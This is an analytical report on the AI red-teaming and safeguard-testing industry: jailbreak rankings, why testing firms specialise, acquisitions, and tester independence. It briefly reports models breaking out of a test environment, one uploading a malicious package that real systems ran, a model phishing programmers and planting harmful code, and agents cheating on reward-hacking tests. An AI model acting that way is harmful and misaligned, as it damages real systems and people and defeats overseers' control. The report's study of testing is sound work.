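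Both findings can be true because Cisco's headline finding is that every model failed at least sometimes, while FAR.AI counts only attacks that work on at least 75% of requests. If every attack in FAR.AI's collection had worked on 60% of the biology requests, FAR.AI would still have reported no universal jailbreaks. The format of the conversations may also explain part of the difference. FAR.AI sent fixed messages, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, and other tests have shown that models resist a single message much better than a longer exchange. The requests may also have differed in difficulty, since it is easier to get a model to give general information about a pathogen than laboratory instructions.

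In Gray Swan's tests, each attempt had a 2.9% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards on biological misuse and a 1.4% chance on chemical misuse. For Gemini 4 Neon, the chances were 6.2% and 5.7%. Both models did slightly worse in biology, the domain that FAR.AI found best protected. These are newer models, and Gray Swan may have used harder attacks or easier questions for biology, so the scores don't show that biology filters have become weaker than chemical ones.

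| | What the score measures | How the testers attack |
|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues, July 2026 | Cost of finding an attack that works on 75% of a domain's requests | Fixed attacks, some with a scripted follow-up |
| Cisco, as reported by Constantin, July 2026 | Share of attacks that succeed | Conversations of up to five turns |
| Gray Swan, November 2026 | Chance of a break in one attempt | Single messages and longer conversations |
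| Artificial Analysis, December 2026 | Refusals of harmful requests, combined with answers to harmless ones | Requests from four public tests, plus common attack techniques |

The rankings also differ in which safeguards they include. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developers' own services, where safety filters may be running, but runs open-weight models itself without separate filters. The index therefore understates how safe an open-weight model is when a business uses it behind a good filter. Testing without filters is sensible for judging misuse, because a criminal who downloads the model won't install them.

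Despite these differences, FAR.AI and Gray Swan both found Google's model easier to break than OpenAI's, using different attacks on different generations of the models. Their agreement is better evidence than either ranking alone, but it covers only two developers' products over a few months. A developer that has done badly can improve quickly by adding defences that its competitors already use. Such improvements can be uneven. Grok 4.5 eliminated the ten biology jailbreaks that the expert had found on Grok 4.3, but the expert found at least as many jailbreaks as before in each of the other four domains.

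## Why separate firms grew up for safeguard testing

Gray Swan and FAR.AI are best known for attacking safeguards, while METR and Irregular are best known for measuring what models can do. No published study explains why the work divided this way. The evidence is indirect and comes mainly from who buys each kind of test, what a tester needs to start, and what the founders did before.

Established security companies were natural candidates to test AI safeguards because they already employed people to break into systems. But the limits of traditional security tests may have left room for new firms. Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*, explains that these tests suit code that behaves predictably. They don't examine the model itself, so they can miss an agent that has valid credentials and approved tools but ignores its instructions or reports work it never did.

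### Who needs the tests

Any business that puts a chatbot or agent in front of customers may want to know how easily people can make it misbehave. Webster and D'Angelo founded Promptfoo in 2024 to help developers test AI applications. They write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that they soon concluded adversarial tests were the biggest obstacle to releasing AI products, especially at large enterprises. More than 350,000 developers have used Promptfoo's software, including teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500. Gray Swan also sells to businesses, and offers to help them prepare for insurers' and regulators' requirements.

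Few of these businesses have a reason to buy a test of weapons knowledge. A capability result describes the model, so everyone who builds on that model can use the same good test. A prompt injection result also depends on the tools, data and instructions that each business gives its agent. If 1,000 companies built agents on the same five models, five sets of capability tests could be enough for all of them, but each company would need its own injection test.

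This reasoning works well for injections and for a company's own rules, such as an airline's refund policy, but badly for jailbreaks that yield help with weapons. All of a developer's ordinary customers share the same biology filters, so the developer is the natural buyer of attacks on those filters, as it is of capability tests. Haize Labs already had Anthropic as a client when it launched and turned to business customers later. Broad demand is therefore a better explanation of how safeguard testers can grow than of why people founded them, although Promptfoo's founders seem to have followed the demand from the start.

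### Irregular's few, rich customers

Capability testing has become a valuable business despite having few buyers. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, builds closed environments in which models attempt cyberattacks. According to Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026), this spares AI developers from needing hundreds of security staff to do the tests by hand. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind hired the company to examine how people might use their models for cyberattacks or fraud, and to recommend ways to prevent it.

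OpenAI cited Irregular's results in its system cards for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, according to Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security*. Irregular also helps the British government assess models' cyber capabilities. It has raised $80 million from investors led by Sequoia and Redpoint, and it already had millions of dollars in annual revenue when it announced the funding.

By September 2026 Irregular had 50 employees and was raising more money at a valuation of $1.5 billion, though the round was not yet final, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026). Promptfoo was reportedly valued at $86 million in July 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*. Irregular's valuation would be more than 17 times as high, even though Promptfoo had far more users. The comparison is rough, because valuations may have risen a lot in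 the 14 months between the two and many of Promptfoo's users presumably paid nothing for its open-source software. Still, it suggests that capability testing can support a company with only a handful of buyers, if they are AI developers with very large budgets.

### What a tester needs to get started

A newcomer can attack a public chatbot with an ordinary account, as FAR.AI did for its leaderboard, and can show its skill by publishing redacted results. Testing weapons-related capability is harder to start, because the tester may need scientific specialists, questions that are too sensitive to publish, and a helpful-only model, which only the developer can supply.

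Outsiders also find it harder to check the results of capability tests. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) observed in *HELM Safety* that METR, Apollo Research and Gryphon had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, but that the wider research community couldn't corroborate their findings. A new capability tester may therefore need a reputation to get access, but need access to build a reputation. A new jailbreaker can avoid this problem by breaking the safeguards on a product that anyone can buy.

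Cyber capability tests also need strong containment, and even a specialist can get it wrong. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that models in Irregular's test environment had reached real systems. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that in one of Anthropic's cases, the model uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. Google's models identified the website they were breaking into as real and stopped. Irregular accepted part of the blame for a wrong internet setting and attributed the rest to how its customers had set up their own software.

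Omer Nevo, Irregular's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Globes that the company had kept all its customers after these failures and that its relationships with them had grown stronger. He has an obvious interest in saying so. If he is right, one reason may be that developers have few other firms to turn to, which would fit the idea that capability testing is hard to enter.

Easy access helps explain why so many groups begin with safeguards, but not why established testers with good access to developers still specialise. A model has little reason to refuse the ordinary tasks in METR's tests of unaided work, so METR can probably do much of this testing without a helpful-only version. Some safeguard tests also need the developer's permission. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that FAR.AI tested GPT-5 for OpenAI before its launch and got past all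 of its real-time safeguards. OpenAI fixed the weakness before release.

### Repeat work and reusable attacks

Safeguard testing might also suit a separate business because customers need it repeatedly. A company has reason to retest its agent whenever the developer updates the model or the company changes the agent's tools or instructions. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), a comparison of 16 products, advises buyers to check whether a tool can run on every software release instead of once a year. Some sellers charge a recurring fee. Enkrypt AI, for example, offers plans at $149 and $1,499 a month.

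But capability tests also become outdated. In July, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that models were learning to hack faster than anyone could build tests for them. For example, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on one of OpenAI's exploit tests.

Safeguard tests cost less to repeat than capability tests. After a small change to an agent, software can run the same attacks again for little money. When a capability test becomes too easy, specialists have to write harder tasks, perhaps for every new generation of models. This helps explain why much safeguard testing became subscription software while capability testing remained closer to research or consulting. It doesn't explain why different organisations do the two jobs, since both involve plenty of repeat work.

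The resale of attack data is a similarly limited explanation. A successful attack is a useful training example for a filter, whereas a capability test score doesn't block anything by itself. Gray Swan uses this as a selling point for Cygnal, its monitoring product. Investors are also putting a lot of money into defence. *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* (Arghire, 2026) describes one such investment, which the company plans to use to expand its protection of AI systems while they run.

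Capability testers can also turn what they learn into defences. Nevo says that Irregular helps developers train their models to be safer. The company has also worked with Anthropic on confidential inference (keeping data secret while a model processes it) and with the research organisation RAND on preventing the theft of models. Reusable attacks therefore better explain why a safeguard tester would add a second product than why the two kinds of testing separated. Nothing in these companies' accounts of themselves suggests that anyone founded a testing firm mainly to collect attacks for a filter.

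### What the founders already knew

Gray Swan's founders came from research on fooling machine-learning systems. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, the company still relies heavily on that research to win customers. For example, it mentions its team's work on "circuit breakers", a method of interrupting a model's internal activity before it produces harmful text.

Similarly, FAR.AI's researchers were studying data poisoning (planting harmful examples in a model's training data) when they discovered that combining jailbreaks with further training was an especially effective way to remove safeguards. Irregular's team, by contrast, includes security experts who had found vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and already knew how to judge whether a model could carry out a serious cyberattack.

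The founders' motives differ less clearly than their skills, and people who worry about powerful AI have evidently chosen both kinds of test. Nevo recalls that he and Dan Lahav, now the chief executive, started Irregular because they expected AI systems to become powerful and autonomous very quickly, and thought someone needed to understand how such systems would behave. METR's tests of unaided work address a similar concern, loss of control, though METR is a nonprofit and Irregular is a company. FAR.AI studies deception by AI models, which is part of the same concern, but its best-known tests are attacks on safeguards.

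Skill therefore explains the separation better than motive does, although the explanation is partly circular, because any successful tester will be good at what it tests. The explanation is strongest for Gray Swan and FAR.AI, which were researching attacks before they worked on the latest models. It is weakest for METR, because the kind of tests it runs is little evidence of what its founders could have done instead.

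### Four kinds of tester

Sorting the main organisations by their legal form and their best-known work gives a simple test of these explanations:

| | Best known for testing safeguards | Best known for testing capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Gray Swan, Promptfoo, Dreadnode | Irregular |
| Nonprofit | FAR.AI | METR |

Demand from ordinary businesses doesn't fully explain which organisations test safeguards and which test capabilities. If it did, companies would test safeguards and nonprofits would test capabilities, but two prominent organisations don't fit this pattern. Irregular, a company, can sell capability tests because a few developers pay well for them. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, can test safeguards without any customers because it has grants and needs only ordinary accounts. Six organisations are too few to rule out a tendency, though, and a fuller list might well show that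 most companies in the field test safeguards.

Three explanations are plausible in a limited form. Demand from businesses probably explains why so many companies test safeguards. Easy access probably explains how quickly both companies and nonprofits could start. The founders' skills seem to explain which organisation took up which kind of test. All three are inferences, and they may reinforce one another, since a researcher who knows how to fool models can start cheaply and then find plenty of customers.

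Developers' safety policies may have added to the split. They separate questions about capabilities from questions about safeguards, so a developer can easily hire different firms to answer them. But none of these causes prevents one organisation from doing both kinds of test.

### Organisations that do both

The UK AI Security Institute is the clearest example of an organization that tests both safeguards and capabilities. It looks for universal jailbreaks and also runs cyber evaluations demanding enough to cause trouble outside the test. In one of them, according to Martin, Claude Mythos 5 posed online as people who didn't exist, tried to phish working programmers and slipped harmful code into an unrelated project. A government needs both results to know how dangerous a model is, whereas a company can run a profitable business on one kind of test. The Institute also has no products to protect.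 This may be why it has combined the two kinds of test more fully than most private firms have.

Irregular says it tests models' potential for misuse and their "resilience when targeted by attackers". It is unclear how much the resilience testing overlaps with Gray Swan's work. Resilience could mean resistance to jailbreaks, but it could also mean resistance to prompt injection or theft, and Irregular's best-documented work for developers is on cyber capabilities.

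Gray Swan now introduces its Frontier Hazard Tracker by saying that it "tests AI models for harmful capabilities", which suggests a larger change than the company's published tests support. Gray Swan's 17 benchmarks include chemical misuse, biological misuse, indirect prompt injection, reward hacking and sycophancy, and none of these five measures the most a model can do. The chemical and biological benchmarks measure how often attackers get past a model's safeguards. The reward-hacking benchmark measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, across 25 scenarios.

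On the reward-hacking test, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. These results are evidence of how the models tend to behave, not of which is more capable, since a model could cheat rarely or often whatever its capability. Gray Swan has therefore moved beyond safeguards mainly into tests of behaviour, which are neither safeguard tests nor capability tests. Its late 2025 contest on how much an AI agent helps people break into networks is better evidence that it tests capabilities than its new slogan is.

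Scale AI has combined the two questions more directly in chemistry. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a benchmark that the company developed with advice from CAISSI, the US government centre previously called CAISI. The benchmark examines whether models give help that could serve either legitimate research or a harmful project, and where their safeguards fall short. Scale's accompanying paper also presents it as a measure of uplift. A set of questions can show what help a model gives, but measuring uplift also requires finding out how far people would get without it.

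FAR.AI is moving from safeguard testing into capability testing. It leads a consortium building evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for the EU's AI Office. It has also released the Safety Gap Toolkit, which measures how much more dangerous an open-weight model becomes when someone removes its safeguards. Developers need both capability and safeguard results to calculate that gap. FAR.AI found that the gap was growing, as one would expect if models gained dangerous knowledge while their safeguards remained just as easy to remove.

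Grading jailbreaks by severity could bring safeguard testing and capability testing closer together. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has proposed a rating scheme that resembles the draft scale from Anthropic and its partners. Both schemes take into account how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker. A jailbreaker can measure how widely an attack works, but may need a biologist or a security expert to judge how much the model's answers add to what an attacker can already do. If developers start to pay for attacks by severity, safeguard testers will have a commercial reason to hire those experts or work with firms that have them.

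### Independent firms or product features

While some testers have been adding new kinds of work, larger companies have been buying others:

| Testing firm | Buyer | Buyer's main business | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPLX | Zscaler | Computer security | November 3, 2025 |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | AI models | March 9, 2026 |
| Enkrypt AI | Anaconda | Data science software | August 4, 2026 |
| Haize Labs | Beacon | Specialised software companies | September 17, 2026 |
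| Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | Computer security | November 2, 2026 |

The details of the SPLX and Enkrypt deals come from Agent Security Index. The buyers announced the Promptfoo and Dreadnode purchases. OpenAI (2026) planned to build automated red-teaming into Frontier, its platform for companies that create and run AI agents, and to keep developing Promptfoo's open-source software. By November, Agent Security Index listed Promptfoo as part of OpenAI, with a free edition that allows up to 10,000 test prompts a month.

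CrowdStrike (2026) announced that it would buy Dreadnode, whose software would add automated testing of models, applications and agents to Falcon, CrowdStrike's main security platform. The software tries more than 100 known attack methods, ranks the weaknesses it finds and relates them to standards security teams already use. CrowdStrike did not disclose the price, but Otto cites a Wall Street Journal report that put it at $95 million. CrowdStrike expected to complete the purchase in the last quarter of its 2027 financial year.

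On the same day, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Fiddler AI, which monitors what agents do and records how they reach decisions. The reported price was $400 million, more than four times the price of Dreadnode. Without the two firms' revenues, nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to the value of monitoring itself. But the higher price fits with HiddenLayer's success in raising money for runtime protection. Customers may be willing to pay more for a product that stops attacks as they happen than for a report on attacks that might work in the future.

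Free software also puts pressure on firms that sell only routine tests. Ten of the 16 tools in Agent Security Index's comparison are open source, including tools from Nvidia, Microsoft and Tencent. Of the six commercial platforms, three now have a larger owner or have agreed to a sale. The comparison doesn't cover the whole market, and a sale doesn't necessarily mean that a business was struggling, since a buyer with thousands of corporate customers could sell far more tests than a start-up could alone.

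Routine testing of businesses' AI agents seems to be becoming a feature of larger products. The testing relies mostly on known attacks, runs automatically and produces reports for security staff who already buy CrowdStrike's or Zscaler's software. Those companies once lacked the skills to test AI models, and buying a specialist firm is a quick way to acquire them. If this inference is right, the skills gap that let specialists into the market will keep narrowing.

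The search for new jailbreaks in the most capable models is harder to absorb because it depends on a few unusually skilled people and developers want outsiders to do some of it. A developer can't get an outside opinion from a testing firm it owns. Gray Swan offers developers "findings rigorous enough to cite in your model card". But the market for this work may be too small to support many companies by itself. Haize Labs' team has moved on to business software, and Gray Swan, even after raising $40 million, sells to businesses as well as AI developers.

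Nonprofits could continue this work even if companies found it unprofitable. FAR.AI announced in 2025 that it had raised more than $30 million and planned to double its staff within 18 months. Companies that also sell protection may be able to continue it too. Three commercial platforms on Agent Security Index's list remain independent. Two of them, Gray Swan and Adversa AI, sell tools that guard agents while they run. The third, Mindgard, is listed only as a tester.

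## Who pays the testers, and how independent they are

Developers pay for much of the outside testing of their safeguards, through contracts or contest prizes. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the clearest public account of the terms. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the result. Jailbreakers may work under different contracts, because OpenAI treats the red-teaming of safeguards as separate from these assessments.

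This rule stops OpenAI from offering a bonus for a clean report, but a tester may still hope that OpenAI will hire it again for the next model.

### How money could affect a result

A developer that commissions a test can decide what the testers attack and what counts as a break. For example, when Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic concluded that its policy allowed everything the model had done. Anthropic may well have been right, but a client that sets the rules can get a flattering result even from an honest tester.

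The developer can also limit how long the testers have. Suppose an expert needs 20 hours on average to find a jailbreak and is equally likely to succeed in any hour. An eight-hour test would miss the jailbreak about 67% of the time, and a 60-hour test about 5%. The developer could use the same sentence to describe either test in a system card.

Control over publication may matter most. Suppose a developer hires four firms, each with an independent 50% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. There is a 94% chance that at least one finds nothing, and the developer could publish only that firm's report. OpenAI's sample contracts would permit something like this. Testers may publish their work for research purposes, but only after OpenAI reviews it and approves it in writing, and the published clause doesn't limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing. The testers' findings and the contract terms are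 both confidential. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after such a review. That is some evidence that OpenAI uses this power reasonably, although outsiders don't know how many reports it has rejected.

A contractor with a few large clients has a reason to find few flaws, mainly when the results will be public. Before a launch, a developer that wants to fix its product will value a tester who finds many flaws, so the same contractor may search hard in private and still prefer a mild public summary. A company that sells defences, by contrast, has a reason to find many flaws.

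### Gray Swan's several businesses

Gray Swan has both kinds of incentive. Developers sponsor its contests and pay it to test their models, and it ranks the same developers on its Frontier Hazard Tracker. It also sells a product that blocks attacks. Its work appears in 11 recent system cards, according to Link. The investors in its 2026 funding round include the venture arms of Snowflake and Samsung, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Snowflake has built Gray Swan's protection into its own AI platform, so at least one investor also gains if businesses worry more about attacks.

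The company also ranks one of its own products. On December 2, 2026, Gray Swan added a prompt-injection result for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so readers can see whose product it is. Cygnet is Gray Swan's name for models it hardens against attack. Nemotron had been the easiest model to break in the Hazard Hunt contest a few days earlier, so a hardened version had plenty of room to show improvement.

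Gray Swan's closest tie to a developer is through Zico Kolter, its cofounder and chief scientist. OpenAI appointed Kolter to its board in August 2024, and the next month he became chair of the board's safety and security committee, which can delay model releases. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, he remained chair of the committee and kept a seat on the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. Gray Swan's May 2026 funding announcement quotes Kolter and names OpenAI as a customer, but doesn't mention his work for OpenAI.

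This creates two conflicts. Gray Swan has a reason to test OpenAI's models leniently, and OpenAI's committee may have to judge evidence produced by its chair's company. OpenAI's models do well in Gray Swan's recent tests, but they also did well on FAR.AI's leaderboard, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came first in Gray Swan's large contest in late 2025. These results show no sign of favouritism, but they can't rule out a small bias. A public rule on when Kolter withdraws from decisions would reassure outsiders more than good behaviour they have to infer.

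Gray Swan hides models' names from contestants so that they can't go easy on a developer they like. This doesn't hide the names from the staff who write the scenarios and set up the AI judge. Gray Swan also keeps its benchmark questions private so that they stay out of training data, but when a tester sends them to a developer's own service, the developer may be able to record them. For similar reasons, OpenAI agrees not to keep data from some assessors.

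Google has tried a technical solution in which an evaluator tests a model without Google being able to see the prompts. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google DeepMind staff expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. The collaborators published only the method, not a score for the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so the public couldn't learn from the test how the model performed.

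Gray Swan promises to publish every result on its tracker. That prevents the trick with the four firms, as long as Gray Swan also runs the same tests on every model. In November, the tracker had 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Gemini 4 Neon, which Gray Swan added a day later. Hazard Hunt covered 26 models but ranked 24. These gaps may have innocent explanations, such as unfinished tests or unreleased models.

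Developers' influence is better documented in the spring 2025 agent contest, where Gray Swan left some models unnamed at their developers' request. This kept customers from learning whose models had failed, though it didn't change any scores.

The tracker also has a written independence policy and a way to report errors. Comparing testers' results is a stronger check, because a biased tester can't control what others find. FAR.AI's and Gray Swan's rankings agree about Google and OpenAI, but both testers have worked for OpenAI. GAO's auditors had no such tie, and ChatGPT failed their test along with the other chatbots.

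### Testers that a competitor partly owns

In June 2025 Meta bought a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI for about $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Reuters reported within days that Google, then Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. OpenAI was also winding down its work with Scale, though it had started before the deal.

Those customers mostly bought training data, and presumably feared that Meta would find out what they were working on. Developers have even more reason to worry about red-teaming, since a red team learns which attacks work on a model before its launch. It is unclear which leading developers still use Scale's red team, partly because OpenAI didn't name the firms that looked for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra. Scale can still test rivals' public models without their consent, as it did in its September 2026 comparison. Meta's stake gives Scale a reason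 to favour Meta's models in such comparisons, but no published evidence shows that it has done so.

Current standards for evaluators deal only partly with this kind of tie. The best known is AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose shares held in them by a competitor of the company they are assessing, but doesn't expressly forbid that competitor to control them. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a research company that Anthropic invested in during April 2025 and that OpenAI chose in November 2026 to assess its systems. Anthropic may have sold its stake since, and there is no evidence that it has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic did have influence, Goodfire would probably be biased towards finding fault with OpenAI.

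American heart associations have a stricter rule for the experts who write their medical guidelines. An expert with ties to a company that makes a competing drug may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. Under a similar rule for safeguard tests, Scale's testers could attack a rival's model, but someone else would do the grading.

### FAR.AI and its clients

FAR.AI ranks developers and also tests privately for some of them. It tried to break GPT-5's safeguards for OpenAI in 2025, and a year later OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two top models on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

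The evidence for favouritism is poor, though it remains a possible explanation. FAR.AI receives grants, so it depends less on any one client than a start-up would. It also publicised its success against GPT-5's safeguards, which was unflattering to OpenAI. Other testers can check much of the leaderboard with ordinary accounts.

A more likely effect of the private work is that clients get practice against the tester's attacks. If FAR.AI shows a client which attacks work and the client blocks them, the client will do better when FAR.AI later uses similar attacks for a public ranking, even if unfamiliar attacks still get through. The same could happen at Gray Swan, which shares contest attacks with sponsors. That would fit Fable 5.1's results, which improved much more against saved contest attacks than against Shade. A tester could reduce the problem by listing its private clients next to their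 scores and keeping some kinds of attack out of its private work.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Since September 2026, developers have begun bringing in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic started with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the planned work includes red-teaming models and testing their safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of testing.

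Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks the money should come from a common pool or from government, but that neither source exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter proposing very different terms. The letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks that evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with the developer they evaluate. Accenture appears to fail this condition. FAR.AI, whose chief executive Adam Gleave signed the letter in a personal capacity, would probably pass, because its paid work for developers consists of testing. Gray Swan's position would depend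 on whether it also sells its defences to the developers it tests.

Anthropic uses a different test of independence. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) rules out evaluators that hold equity in the company or depend on it. Accenture can argue that it doesn't depend on Anthropic. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. A small jailbreaking firm could be far more dependent on a much smaller contract. But a limit on dependence misses part of the conflict, because Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI and could lose some of that work after a damning report on Claude.

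By October Anthropic had also brought in METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept the power to demand that some sensitive findings be redacted. A week after Anthropic's update, Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether the company's approach would create meaningful oversight.

METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, published on November 5, gives a mixed picture of METR's independence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redactions limited what readers could check. METR still concluded that Anthropic's last risk report had understated the acceleration, despite the access and hospitality Anthropic had given it.

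One of the evaluators on that assessment was also in talks with Anthropic about a job. The AEF-1 checklist covers only whether evaluators work for the developer or a direct competitor while doing the evaluation, so METR could correctly answer no. Bak-Coleman cites METR's disclosures for the job talks, which suggests that METR disclosed them although the checklist did not require it. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

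Few people can test leading models, and they often move between developers and evaluators, so a ban on recent employees could leave too few testers. This shortage is a poor reason not to disclose, though, and PNAS's rule requires only disclosure.

The testers' other funders may have interests too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) links many of the Forum's members to donors associated with effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into preventing AI catastrophes. Such donors might welcome alarming results. But some donors may own shares in AI companies, which would give them a reason to prefer reassuring results, and AEF-1 doesn't require them to disclose those shares. Neither possibility is evidence that a donor has influenced a test.

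OpenAI named its first group of embedded evaluators on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They come from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and OpenAI's protocols for them cover conflict-of-interest disclosures, cooling-off periods and disputes. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that researchers who spoke to NPR thought the programme fell far short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

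Apollo obtained one useful concession from OpenAI, which agreed to let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Firms that jailbreak models would benefit from the same right. Even if the attacks have to stay secret, a firm could tell readers that it had three days for testing, that some layers of the safeguards were off limits, or that the client had changed the grading.

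### Pooled money, assigned testers and the right to publish

People have proposed several ways to make testers more independent, and each deals with a different part of the problem:

| Remedy | What it would reduce | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | A tester's fear of losing a client's money | The developer's choice of tester, and its control over access |
| Assignment by a third party | The advantage of hiring a lenient tester | Limits on scope, time and publication |
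| Government testing | Testers' dependence on developers' fees | Developers' power to refuse, where testing is voluntary |
| A guaranteed right to publish | Selective reporting | Narrow tests, and testers' own wish for repeat work |

Pooled funding would work only if developers couldn't withdraw their share after a bad result. The Forum's letter asks for this kind of protection, along with protection from lawsuits meant to punish evaluators for unwelcome findings. If the developers' own association decided who received the money, testers would still have a reason to please developers as a group, though less reason to please any one of them.

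Good evidence from pollution auditing supports combining pooled funding with assignment. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own auditors. Under that system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

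The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether assignment, pooled money or the repeat measurements mattered most. Red-team results are also harder to check than emissions reports. A second measurement can show that an auditor lied about emissions, but if a second red team finds a jailbreak that the first one missed, the first may just have been unlucky or less skilled. Random assignment could also send a cyber specialist to test a biology filter, so an assigning body would probably have to choose at random from firms qualified for the particular test.

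It would also need a common method. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, acknowledges that capability assessors design their tests differently and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance to make the depth of an outside review clearer. They range from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checks that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. A claim that outsiders found no jailbreak would be more useful if it came with one of these levels.

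Government testers don't need a developer's fee, but they may still need its permission. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). If a developer can turn away a government tester, that tester also has some reason to stay on good terms with it. A law requiring developers to give access would remove that reason. Officials may have political interests, so their results need outside checks too.

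A right to publish would be cheaper than the other remedies and wouldn't require a new institution, but it needs some limits while a jailbreak still works. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. The Forum's letter accepts a time-limited process for removing material that would endanger security, privacy, trade secrets or the public.

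A developer could claim that almost any detail of an attack on its safeguards endangers security. The right would therefore need to cover a short list of facts that give attackers little help: who paid, which version and layers the testers attacked, how many hours they had, how many breaks they reported, how many of those the developer accepted, and whether it has fixed them. If readers had these facts from every firm the developer hired, they could spot a test that was too short or a missing report.
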